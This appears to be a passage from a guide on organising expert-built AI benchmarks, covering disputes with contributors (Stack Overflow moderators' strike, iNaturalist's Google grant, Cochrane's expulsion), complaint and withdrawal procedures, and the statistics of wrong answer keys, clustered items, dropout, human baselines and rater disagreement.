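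A dispute can move down this table if nobody deals with it. The FrontierMath funding dispute was about the use of the work, but it could easily have become one about control if Epoch AI had refused to change its rules.

### Why silence can be a bad sign

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyal members tend to complain first.

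An expert who complains still thinks the organiser might fix the problem. After two unanswered emails, the same expert may just decline the next invitation and say they are busy. Complaints can therefore fall either because the organiser fixed the problem or because the experts who minded it have left.

Complaints can fall because the people who complained have left. Suppose eight of 40 reviewers complain in the first round, and there are only two complaints in the second. By then 16 reviewers have left, including six of the eight who complained, so 75% of the complainers have left, compared with 31% of everyone else. An organiser can only see this pattern by recording complaints in the contribution log next to each person's later activity.

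Some experts announce that they are leaving. In *taxonomy strike*, a specialist on the wildlife website iNaturalist stopped work after another user blocked them, which prevented the specialist from adding identifications to that user's records. The specialist blamed the site's rule for allowing this. Organisers can at least learn from such a post which rule to reconsider.

### The Stack Overflow moderators' strike

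Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, is the largest of more than 170 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. A company owns the network, while volunteers write the answers and elect moderators. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, moderators began removing many poor AI-generated answers. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told them to stop suspending users for posting such answers. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private one, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025).

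The company had a reasonable concern. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that the company wanted strict evidence before anyone suspended a user, because AI detectors were inaccurate and moderators' intuition was unreliable. Moderators replied that they mostly relied on other signs. The two sides could have tested this together, but the company imposed the rule without consulting the moderators and barred them from sharing its details.

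Moderators announced a strike on 5 June. Many ordinary users joined in and stopped asking, answering or voting, and spam soon piled up. Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 people, who traced much of the anger to earlier events. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning. It had also recently stopped publishing the "data dump", a free copy of everything volunteers had written. One former moderator thought there would have been no strike if the AI problem had come up in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

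Three elected representatives of the strikers then negotiated with three company representatives, on a private chat server that neither side controlled alone. They reached an agreement on 2 August:

- Moderators could remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones.
- The company would keep the data free.
- Moderators would get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network.
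- Moderators could vote on whether the company had broken its agreement with them. If they found that it had, it would have to reverse the action and apologise publicly.

The draft voting rule required at least 20% of the 541 moderators to vote and 90% of those voting to agree, so a little over a tenth of voters could block a finding. A lower threshold would have made the promise more useful.

The negotiators also discovered that the appeals system barely worked. Moderators had been telling unhappy users to contact the company, expecting staff to investigate. But staff had instructions almost never to question a moderator about a decision, and they upheld most decisions by default. An organiser can check for the same problem by following one real complaint through to the end.

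Moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, a wider community poll favored ending it by 130 to 7, and the call to strike ended on 7 August. The groups involved resumed work, but some of those Wu and colleagues interviewed now contributed less, and others had moved to Codidact, a nonprofit alternative that volunteers had started after the 2019 dispute. One interviewee said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

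It is hard to say how many people the network lost because of the strike. Activity on Stack Overflow was already falling as chatbots spread, so total contributions don't show how much of the decline the strike caused. The researchers also interviewed 14 of the 195 people they had contacted, at least a year later.

The agreement did not settle who could use the volunteers' work. When Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. Werdmuller (2024) quotes a press report that they were particularly angry about the company's "rapid flip-flop" on generative AI. Zamani and Conboy followed contributors' reactions to the company's AI ventures and found concerns about attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. Better rules for moderators could address only some of these concerns.

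### iNaturalist's Google grant

More than 3.7 million people use iNaturalist to record wildlife, and about 430,000 of them help identify the species. On 10 June 2025 the nonprofit that runs it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to develop a generative AI tool. The tool would explain how to tell similar species apart, apparently by summarising comments that identifiers had written for each other.

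Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that users worried about the environmental cost, wrong advice and the effect on professional taxonomists, and that some said they would delete their accounts. Others resented how they had found out about the grant. In *What is this*, a long thread on iNaturalist's forum, users shared Google's announcement, which said the project would convert "thousands of identification remarks" into explanations.

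iNaturalist responded quickly at first. On 11 June it promised to drop the demo if it was unhelpful, damaged data quality or had an outsized environmental impact. Scott Loarie, the executive director, apologised on the forum for having "really screwed up the communication" and said that Google would get nothing in return for the grant. Personal contact seems to have helped. A commenter quoted in *Google bribes iNaturalist to use generative AI* decided not to delete anything yet after reading a second-hand account of somebody's conversation with the organisation.

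The updates then stopped, and one user complained of seven weeks of silence. Another replied that staff had promised only a demo by the end of the year and had no detailed plan to share. Both points were fair. iNaturalist could easily have promised to post on a particular date, even if it had nothing new to report.

The organisation handled its next step much better, trying the idea on its own staff's comments and then asking experienced identifiers for permission to use theirs. The first version, a demo that iNaturalist (2025) released in December, used comments from 28 of these volunteers and four staff members. Filtering reduced their almost 1.27 million comments to about 44,000 on 173 species, and the demo covered 150 of those species. iNaturalist linked each summary to the original comments and kept the demo separate from the main site.

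Reactions were mixed. One user expected to write more useful comments because other people would now find them. Another said that reading about AI being better and faster made them less motivated to identify anything. In the later discussion of *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, a user who tried the tips for a common ladybird reported that they separated it from another group of ladybirds but not from two close relatives, which can have the same markings.

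One forum member's claim that the announcement had driven away almost 20% of active users was misleading. The count did fall from 488,000 in early June to 401,000 some weeks later, but much of the fall happened on 5 June, before the announcement. A staff member explained in *What is this* that iNaturalist had stopped counting people as active just because its software had updated one of their old identifications. Activity also drops every year after a large spring event, and a year earlier the count had been only about 380,000.

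The total could still hide the loss of a few specialists. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a user noticed that a survey of people with more than 2,000 identifications included about 230 who had joined in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 150 from 2024 and 75 from 2025. However, recent members have had less time to make that many identifications. There is no good evidence of a mass departure, and National Biodiversity Network's *iNaturalistUK Year in Review 2025* reports continuing growth in Britain.

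### The expulsion at Cochrane

Cochrane is an international network of researchers who review medical evidence. In September 2018 its governing board expelled Peter Gøtzsche, a co-founder and board member who ran its Nordic centre. Gøtzsche had accused the organisation of becoming too friendly to industry (Enserink, 2018, *Evidence-based medicine group expels internal critic*).

The two sides disagreed about the reason. Gøtzsche wrote in the Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018) that the board had given no clear justification beyond accusing him of bringing Cochrane into disrepute. Cochrane (2018) said he had breached the trustees' code of conduct and had been able to respond during and after an independent review. A board member quoted by BMJ (2018) said the legal assessment had essentially cleared Gøtzsche of breaking a different rule on speaking for the organisation,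 and that his opponents had then looked for other reasons.

The votes suggest that the board was more divided over the penalty than over the breach. According to Cochrane, 11 members voted on 13 September that Gøtzsche had broken the code, and a majority voted to end his membership. Gøtzsche said six of the 13 members voted to expel him. Both accounts can be right if he did not vote and someone else abstained.

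Four members resigned the next day. In *Why we resigned*, Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018) wrote that they could not in good conscience go along with the decision. If Gøtzsche did not vote against himself, at least three of these four must have agreed that he had broken the code. A warning or suspension might have kept them on the board.

The board then asked two appointed members to leave, to keep the balance between elected and appointed seats. This left six of the original 13 members, according to *Peter Gøtzsche’s Expulsion Triggers Mass Resignation*. Cochrane confirmed the expulsion on 26 September, but more than three months later Newman (2019) wrote in *Has Cochrane lost its way?* that the dispute had not settled.

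The board may have been right about Gøtzsche's conduct. But when leaders punish a critic, other members can't easily tell whether the reason is the conduct or the criticism. It helps if people the critic has not criticised decide the case, name the specific rule that was broken, and vote separately on the penalty.

### Contractors' lawsuits over pay

Contractors for data vendors have taken some disputes to court. Workers sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and another vendor, Surge AI, in May 2025. They alleged that the companies had wrongly classified them as independent contractors and underpaid them as a result. Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay, but contractors generally are not.

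Filing a lawsuit does not prove its claims, and companies often settle without admitting anything. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI's pay practices and dropped the inquiry in May 2025, but dropping it did not mean the department had found that the company followed the law.

Under California's main test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade. The second is hard to show for a company that sells expert-made data, although the law has exceptions for some professions. A nonprofit that sets experts' hours and supervises their work should get legal advice before calling them contractors, even if it pays well.

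### A complaints procedure

Contributors need a named contact outside the project's leadership, so that they can complain about the director to someone else. This could be a university ombudsperson or a retired scientist on a fixed fee. The contact should be able to read the contracts and the contribution log, and to publish a disagreement with the leadership.

The Rust programming language project's moderation team resigned in November 2021 because it could not hold the core leadership to the project's rules. Six months later, Rust Blog's *Concluding the events of last November* (2022) acknowledged that the handling of the case had done harm. It said that everyone involved remained in good standing and that the project was working with professional mediators on better procedures. These procedures would have been easier to set up before anyone resigned.

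Deadlines keep complaints from being forgotten. The contact could acknowledge each one within three working days, settle pay disputes within ten, and decide on contested answers within 30. If the organiser misses the deadline on a pay claim under, say, $500, it should pay without further review.

A public error log should list each item's number, the date of the report, the decision and any effect on scores. It should include rejected reports too, so readers can see how often the organiser disagrees with its critics. For held-out items, the log can describe the problem as "ambiguous wording" or "wrong sign in the answer" without revealing the question.

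Organisers should release corrections in numbered versions, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath in 2026, and include the version number with every published score. If an organiser quietly edits an answer key, two models graded on different versions can appear to have taken the same test.

The rules should also let contributors criticise the project in public, provided they don't reveal secret items. Nobody should lose pay, authorship or future invitations for such criticism. Leaders can easily drop a critic by not inviting them again, so the contact should review any decision not to reinvite someone who complained in the past year.

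### An author who contests a correction

One question in a 200-question chemistry test might ask how many stereoisomers 1,2-dimethylcyclohexane has, meaning versions of the molecule with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space. The question's author gives the answer as three. A reviewer changes it to six, because the ring can also flip between two shapes and the question doesn't say to ignore this. The organiser publishes scores using the new answer, and the author objects that chemists normally don't count those shapes separately.

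The contact replies within three days and marks the item as "under review" in the public log. Two chemists who haven't seen either answer then solve the question. Both answer three, but one adds that the wording also allows six. The author's answer follows the usual convention, and the reviewer has found an ambiguity.

Model A had answered three and Model B had answered six, so the decision affects the published ranking:

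| Treatment of the item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is six (as published) | 122 of 200 (61.0%) | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
| Correct answer is three | 123 of 200 (61.5%) | 122 of 200 (61.0%) |
| Item removed | 122 of 199 (61.3%) | 122 of 199 (61.3%) |

The fairest solution is to remove the item from the current version and report a tie. The next version can restore the question with the words "ignoring ring flips" added and three as the answer. Both models must answer it again because the wording has changed. The organiser keeps the old scores in the log and writes to both experts before publishing the decision. The question's author keeps the fee, since the organiser accepted the question in good faith.

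If the two chemists had disagreed, a third opinion might not have helped. An item that specialists still dispute after 30 days should be removed from the scored set, even if its author is convinced it is correct.

### Whether experts should be able to withdraw items

A right to withdraw items protects experts if the organiser changes the terms, but one angry expert could use it to damage a test that many others built. If a virologist wrote 12 of a test's 20 virology questions and withdrew them all, the remaining eight would be a poor measure of a model's ability in virology.

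Withdrawing questions can also distort scores. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly, and an author with ties to its developer withdraws ten that it got wrong. The model's score rises from 50% to 52.6%.

iNaturalist has had this problem for years. David K (2016), in *Questions around deleted accounts*, pointed out that deleting an account also deleted the identifications its owner had made for other people. Records that relied on them lost their "research grade" status. In *How did about 50 species disappear from our project without notice?*, a user explained that when the only specialist on a group leaves, a record can go back to a vague label such as the family name. Unless someone remembers what the specialist wrote, that knowledge is gone.

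There is also a good argument for letting experts leave. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* argues that platforms are more likely to listen when communities can go elsewhere without losing their data. Refusing withdrawal doesn't guarantee that the material will be safe either, since contributors can damage it themselves, as Stack Overflow users did when they defaced their own answers.

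Experts should be able to stop working whenever they like, but there should be limits on withdrawing the items they have written. An author should be able to withdraw an item for any reason until the organiser shares it or uses it in a published score. After that, the item should stay in the existing version of the evaluation so that others can check old results. The author can still have their name removed and ask the organiser to leave the item out of future versions, with perhaps 60 days' notice so that somebody can write a replacement.

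If the organiser has broken its terms, for example by giving items to a developer for training, the author should not have to wait 60 days. The organiser should also immediately stop sharing an item if it turns out to be dangerous or to contain someone else's confidential research.

iNaturalist's software already has a useful model for this. When users withdraw a single identification, it no longer counts, but a record of it remains visible. An evaluation can retire an item in the same way by keeping its number, dates and reason for withdrawal in the public log, and a sealed copy of the question for anyone who later needs to check a score.

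## Measuring how participation affects the results

When experts drop out, hurry their reviews or do too large a share of the work, the published score can be wrong, or look more precise than it is. An organiser can often estimate the effect with a short formula, using figures from the contribution log.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a fraction e of a test's answer keys are wrong. A model solves a fraction p of the items, and on those with wrong keys its answer matches the key a fraction q of the time. Its score will be:

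measured score = (1 − e)p + eq

Humanity's Last Exam estimates that experts disagree with about 18% of its official answers in biology, chemistry and health. If all of those official answers were wrong, a model that could solve 90% of the questions and never matched a wrong official answer would score 0.82 × 0.9 = 74%, and a perfect model would score 82%.

If q is the same for every model, wrong answer keys narrow the gaps between models but don't change their order. The order can change if one model shares the authors' mistakes, perhaps because some authors used it to check their solutions. A model with p = 85% and q = 30% would score 75% and appear to beat the model with p = 90%.

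FrontierMath shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's audit later corrected or removed 43% of the problems. If correct answers to those problems earned no credit, the highest possible score was about 57.3%, and GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of the problems without faults (51.7 / 57.3).

That estimate is probably a little high. GPT-5.5 may have earned points on some faulty problems, or the faulty ones may have been harder than the rest. In June, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, led the corrected leaderboard with 87% on the same tiers. The rise from 52% to 87% reflects both a better model and better answer keys, so it doesn't measure the effect of the correction alone. Alibaba's revision of Humanity's Last Exam allows a fairer comparison because GPT-5.2 was tested on both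 versions. It scored 10 points higher on the revised one.

Epoch AI found that scores on the corrected FrontierMath were higher across the board and rankings were similar. The earlier repair of two Tier 4 problems, each worth 2.1 percentage points, helped some models more than others. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 gained credit for both problems, three more models or versions gained credit for one, and the rest gained nothing. A wrong answer key tends to hurt strong models most because they are the most likely to have answered correctly.

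Errors in grading can also change which model comes first. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares how two AI judges marked five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics questions. On the hardest questions, the older judge scored one model 12 points lower than the newer judge, and another 3.9 points higher. Switching to the newer judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place overall.

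Mathematicians then examined 100 cases where the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answer. In 11 of them, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, even though a mathematician had already gone through the whole set twice. An organiser with limited review time could start with the items that graders disagree on.

### Many items from few authors

Questions by the same author tend to be similar. A virologist who studies influenza will probably write several questions about influenza, and a model that is strong on that subject may get them all right. Ten such questions provide less information about the model than ten questions from ten virologists.

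The design effect measures how much information this loses. If each author writes m items, and ρ is the correlation between a model's scores on two items by the same author, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The table assumes 400 items, ρ = 0.1 and a model that scores 50%.

| Who wrote the 400 items | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | 95% margin |
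|---|---|---|---|
| 100 authors, four items each | 1.3 | 308 | ±5.6 points |
| 100 authors, ten with 22 items each and 90 with two each | 2.2 | 182 | ±7.3 points |
| Five authors, 80 items each | 8.9 | 45 | ±14.6 points |

In the uneven case, m is an average that weights each author by their number of items: (10 × 22² + 90 × 2²) / 400 = 13. A test can therefore be narrow even if it has many authors. Soohak's organisers found that paying by the item encourages this unevenness.

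The ρ of 0.1 is an assumption, and real values can be higher. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on tests with related questions. For DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was about three times the one that treated every question as independent. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was nearly two, which implies a ρ of about 0.3.

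Questions that share a passage or a problem are probably more alike than questions that share only an author. An organiser can calculate the clustered standard error from a model's scores by treating each author as a group. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions. With only five authors, even the clustered error is unreliable, and the only real remedy is to recruit more authors.

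*Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues against using the usual error bars on tests that small. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private problems, which Epoch AI reported as 2% with a standard error of 2%. The usual 95% interval would run from −2% to 6%, but a score can't be negative. A Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 0.4% to 11%.

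The choice of statistical test can also affect whether a difference looks real. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. The standard large-sample test gives a p-value of 0.03, which researchers would normally call significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives 0.07, so Epoch AI was right not to treat the gap as significant.

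### When the people who leave are different

Dropout biases an average only if those who leave would have given different results from those who stay. If d is the share who leave, S is the average among those who stay, and L is what the average would have been among those who left, then:

bias = d × (S − L)

Suppose 40 experts start a test to set a human baseline and 16 drop out. Those who finish average 50%, but those who left would have averaged 35%, perhaps because they left when the questions became too hard. The published baseline is 50%, but the whole group would have averaged 44%. A model that scores 47% therefore looks worse than the experts, even though it scores higher than the whole group would have.

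A high dropout rate doesn't prove that a result is biased. The forecasting tournament lost half its experts, but even a loss that large would leave the average unchanged if the people who left would have answered like those who stayed. The organiser rarely knows L, but can calculate the lowest and highest possible averages for the full group. In the example, these are 30%, if everyone who left would have scored zero, and 70%, if they would all have had perfect scores. Asking people to answer five questions before they leave would narrow this range considerably.

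Losing referees between rounds can cause the same problem. Suppose half of the referees are strict and accept 30% of a model's answers, while the other half accept 50%. The model scores 40%. If half of the strict referees then leave, the same answers would score about 43%, and the model would appear to have improved.

### METR's productivity study

The evaluation organisation METR encountered selective participation in a study of whether AI makes programmers faster. The original trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial included 16 developers, according to Fortune, and 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

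METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. By then many developers relied on AI and did not want to do half their work without it, so some refused to take part. Others joined but withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which 30% to 50% of developers said they had done (METR, 2026). One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

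Returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new developers' tasks took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks both figures probably understate the speed-up, because the missing developers and tasks are likely those that AI helps most. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that people nevertheless repeated the 18% figure as a finding.

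To see how much the missing tasks could matter, suppose developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have saved 50% of the time on those and 4% on the rest. If all tasks were equally long, the average saving would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 13%, about three times the measured 4%. The real share of withheld tasks is unknown, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks.

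METR's view of the direction of the bias is plausible, but it depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI would speed up. Developers in the first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If developers' expectations were no more accurate in the second trial, the tasks they withheld may not have been the ones on which AI would have saved the most time. METR also notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

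The pay cut makes the cause harder to identify. METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI, but acknowledges that the lower rate probably contributed. Keeping the old rate would have cost more but ruled out one explanation. An organiser who has to cut pay between rounds could keep the old rate for a few randomly chosen participants to see whether they behave differently.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay and tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. As fewer people are willing to work without AI, safety trials that compare novices with and without AI help may face the same difficulty.

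### Human baselines from a few experts

A baseline from a handful of experts can be very imprecise even if each expert answers hundreds of questions. The table shows the margin of error in the experts' average score due to the choice of experts, assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Number of experts | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±50 points |
| 5 | ±25 points |
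| 10 | ±14 points |
| 15 | ±11 points |
| 30 | ±7 points |

Results depend partly on which experts took part, and asking each expert more questions won't reduce the uncertainty from this much. *HugAgent* (2025), a test of how well models simulate individual people's reasoning, measures this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its 54 participants and recalculating the results. Rerunning the models would have measured only how much their answers varied between runs.

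McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, a report that uses a human baseline must give at least the number of participants, their qualifications and their performance. For full credit, it must also describe recruitment, give the uncertainty and disclose differences between the human and AI tests. McCaslin and colleagues say researchers should ideally choose the sample size with a power calculation, which works out how many people they need to detect a difference that matters.

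Many benchmark reports omit a human baseline or important details about it. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests of models that interpret images and found a human baseline in only 49, just one of which gave the annotators' time limit. Percentages can also hide how few people took part. *SciPredict* (2026) sensibly recruited its baseline experts separately from its question writers and matched them to questions in their field, but its percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, including only seven physicists.

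Recruiting more experts can be hard. The plan for a software study, *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?* (2026), calls for 15 to 20 experts per task, with an expected response rate of 2% to 5%. Getting 15 responses at those rates takes 300 to 750 invitations.

One way to choose the sample size is to keep recruiting until the average stops changing. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI personas give consistent answers, did this with 63 people in five waves. It compared everyone recruited so far with everyone recruited up to the previous wave. In the last comparison, 53 of the 63 people were in both groups, so a large difference was unlikely. Participants also recruited each other, and an average among acquaintances may be unrepresentative even if it is stable.

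The payment terms can bias a baseline too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, hired qualified biologists, gave them up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each task they finished, which is $40 an hour for someone who needed all five. If those who got stuck gave up because they expected no payment, the baseline would overrepresent the successful ones. Paying for any serious attempt, finished or not, would avoid this.

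Organisers can also inflate a baseline by using the same answers both to choose the items and to calculate the baseline. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) had four people try each of 315 simple tasks, and they got 80.3% right. It dropped tasks that fewer than three people had solved, and after further selection the same people's accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. Some of that rise is luck. Even if every task had the same 80% success rate, keeping only those with at least three correct answers would raise the apparent accuracy to 87.5%. Testing four new people on each remaining task would give a fairer baseline.

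### When referees disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages, using a shared rubric with eight factors, such as safety. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and values near 0 mean almost none. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where clear answers matter most for a safety test.

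Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Their average ratings on some factors differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If the most lenient member of a three-person panel left and the replacement rated 1.69 points lower, the average would fall by 0.56 points even if the model hadn't changed.

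Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging principled differences produces a compromise that none of the experts may endorse. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 have the same average as three ratings of 3, but only the first set includes an expert who thinks the reply is terrible. If the disagreement were random, adding experts would fix the low reliability. By the standard formula for averaging raters, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about ten psychiatrists starting from 0.30, and about 40 starting from 0.09.

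Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is. They also had to judge single replies without a patient's history, and reliability looks lower when the replies are all similar in quality. Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), annotators labelled AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe and agreed 88.9% of the time. Their reliability was 0.76 on a related scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AURA-Eval* also removed four scenarios in which the user's request was too ambiguous to label. An organiser could likewise ask psychiatrists whether a reply misses an explicit mention of suicide, and report their broader opinions separately.

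### When a safety threshold depends on the score

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 75% of a 400-item virology test. Its new model scores 70%. The usual margin of error is 4.5 points, so even the top of the range, 74.5%, is below the threshold. The developer therefore releases the model without the safeguards.

If 100 authors wrote four items each and ρ is 0.1, the margin of error grows to 5.1 points and the range just crosses the threshold. If 5% of the answer keys are also wrong and the model never matches them, the best estimate of its success rate rises to 73.7% and the top of the range to 79%. If five authors had written all the items, the range would reach 83% even if every answer key were correct.

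McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" a dangerous capability and which would "rule out" one. Wrong answer keys usually lower a model's score, so a low score on a faulty test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, though a high score is still a warning. If the threshold is expert-level performance, an inflated human baseline also makes the model look safer than it is. Having few question writers or few baseline experts can cause errors in either direction.

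A cautious rule would require the top of the range, rather than the score itself, to stay below the threshold. This would sometimes trigger safeguards that a model doesn't need, and the resulting delay could be expensive. But it would give the developer a reason to pay for more authors and better checking, since a more precise test is less likely to cause a false alarm. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to call the test unreliable only when the score is inconvenient.

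### What to report

STREAM's checklist covers graders, human baselines and quality control, but not return rates or the number of items per author. The entries below, for an imaginary 400-item test, would fit on a page.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Referees invited, accepted and returning | Invited 168 and 84 accepted. Of these, 50 returned for round two and 30 for round three. An appendix gives the numbers by subfield. |
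| Why people left | Of the 54 who left, 29 had no time, six objected to the funder and 19 did not reply. |
| Items per author | 100 authors. Ten wrote 22 items each and 90 wrote two each. Error margins treat each author as a group. |
| Review time | A median of 55 minutes per item. Reviewers solved 310 items before seeing the key. |
| Human baseline | 20 virologists started and 15 finished. They averaged 48%, with a margin of 11 points. The five who left had averaged 37% on the items they completed. |
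| Disagreement | Referees agreed on 82% of answers. An appendix gives the model's score from each referee. |
| Funding and access | Developer A paid for the test and holds 150 items with their solutions. |
| Corrections | Version 1.2 changed nine keys and removed two items. The report gives every model's score before and after. |

Most of these numbers come from the contribution log. The reasons for leaving and the early scores of baseline experts who dropped out are harder to recover later, so the organiser should collect them as people leave. When an answer key is corrected, publishing the same model's scores under the old and new keys lets readers separate the effect of the correction from real progress.

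Some details may be too sensitive to publish, such as the number of specialists in a field so small that readers could identify them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The body could confirm that at least three qualified people checked each item without revealing who they were.
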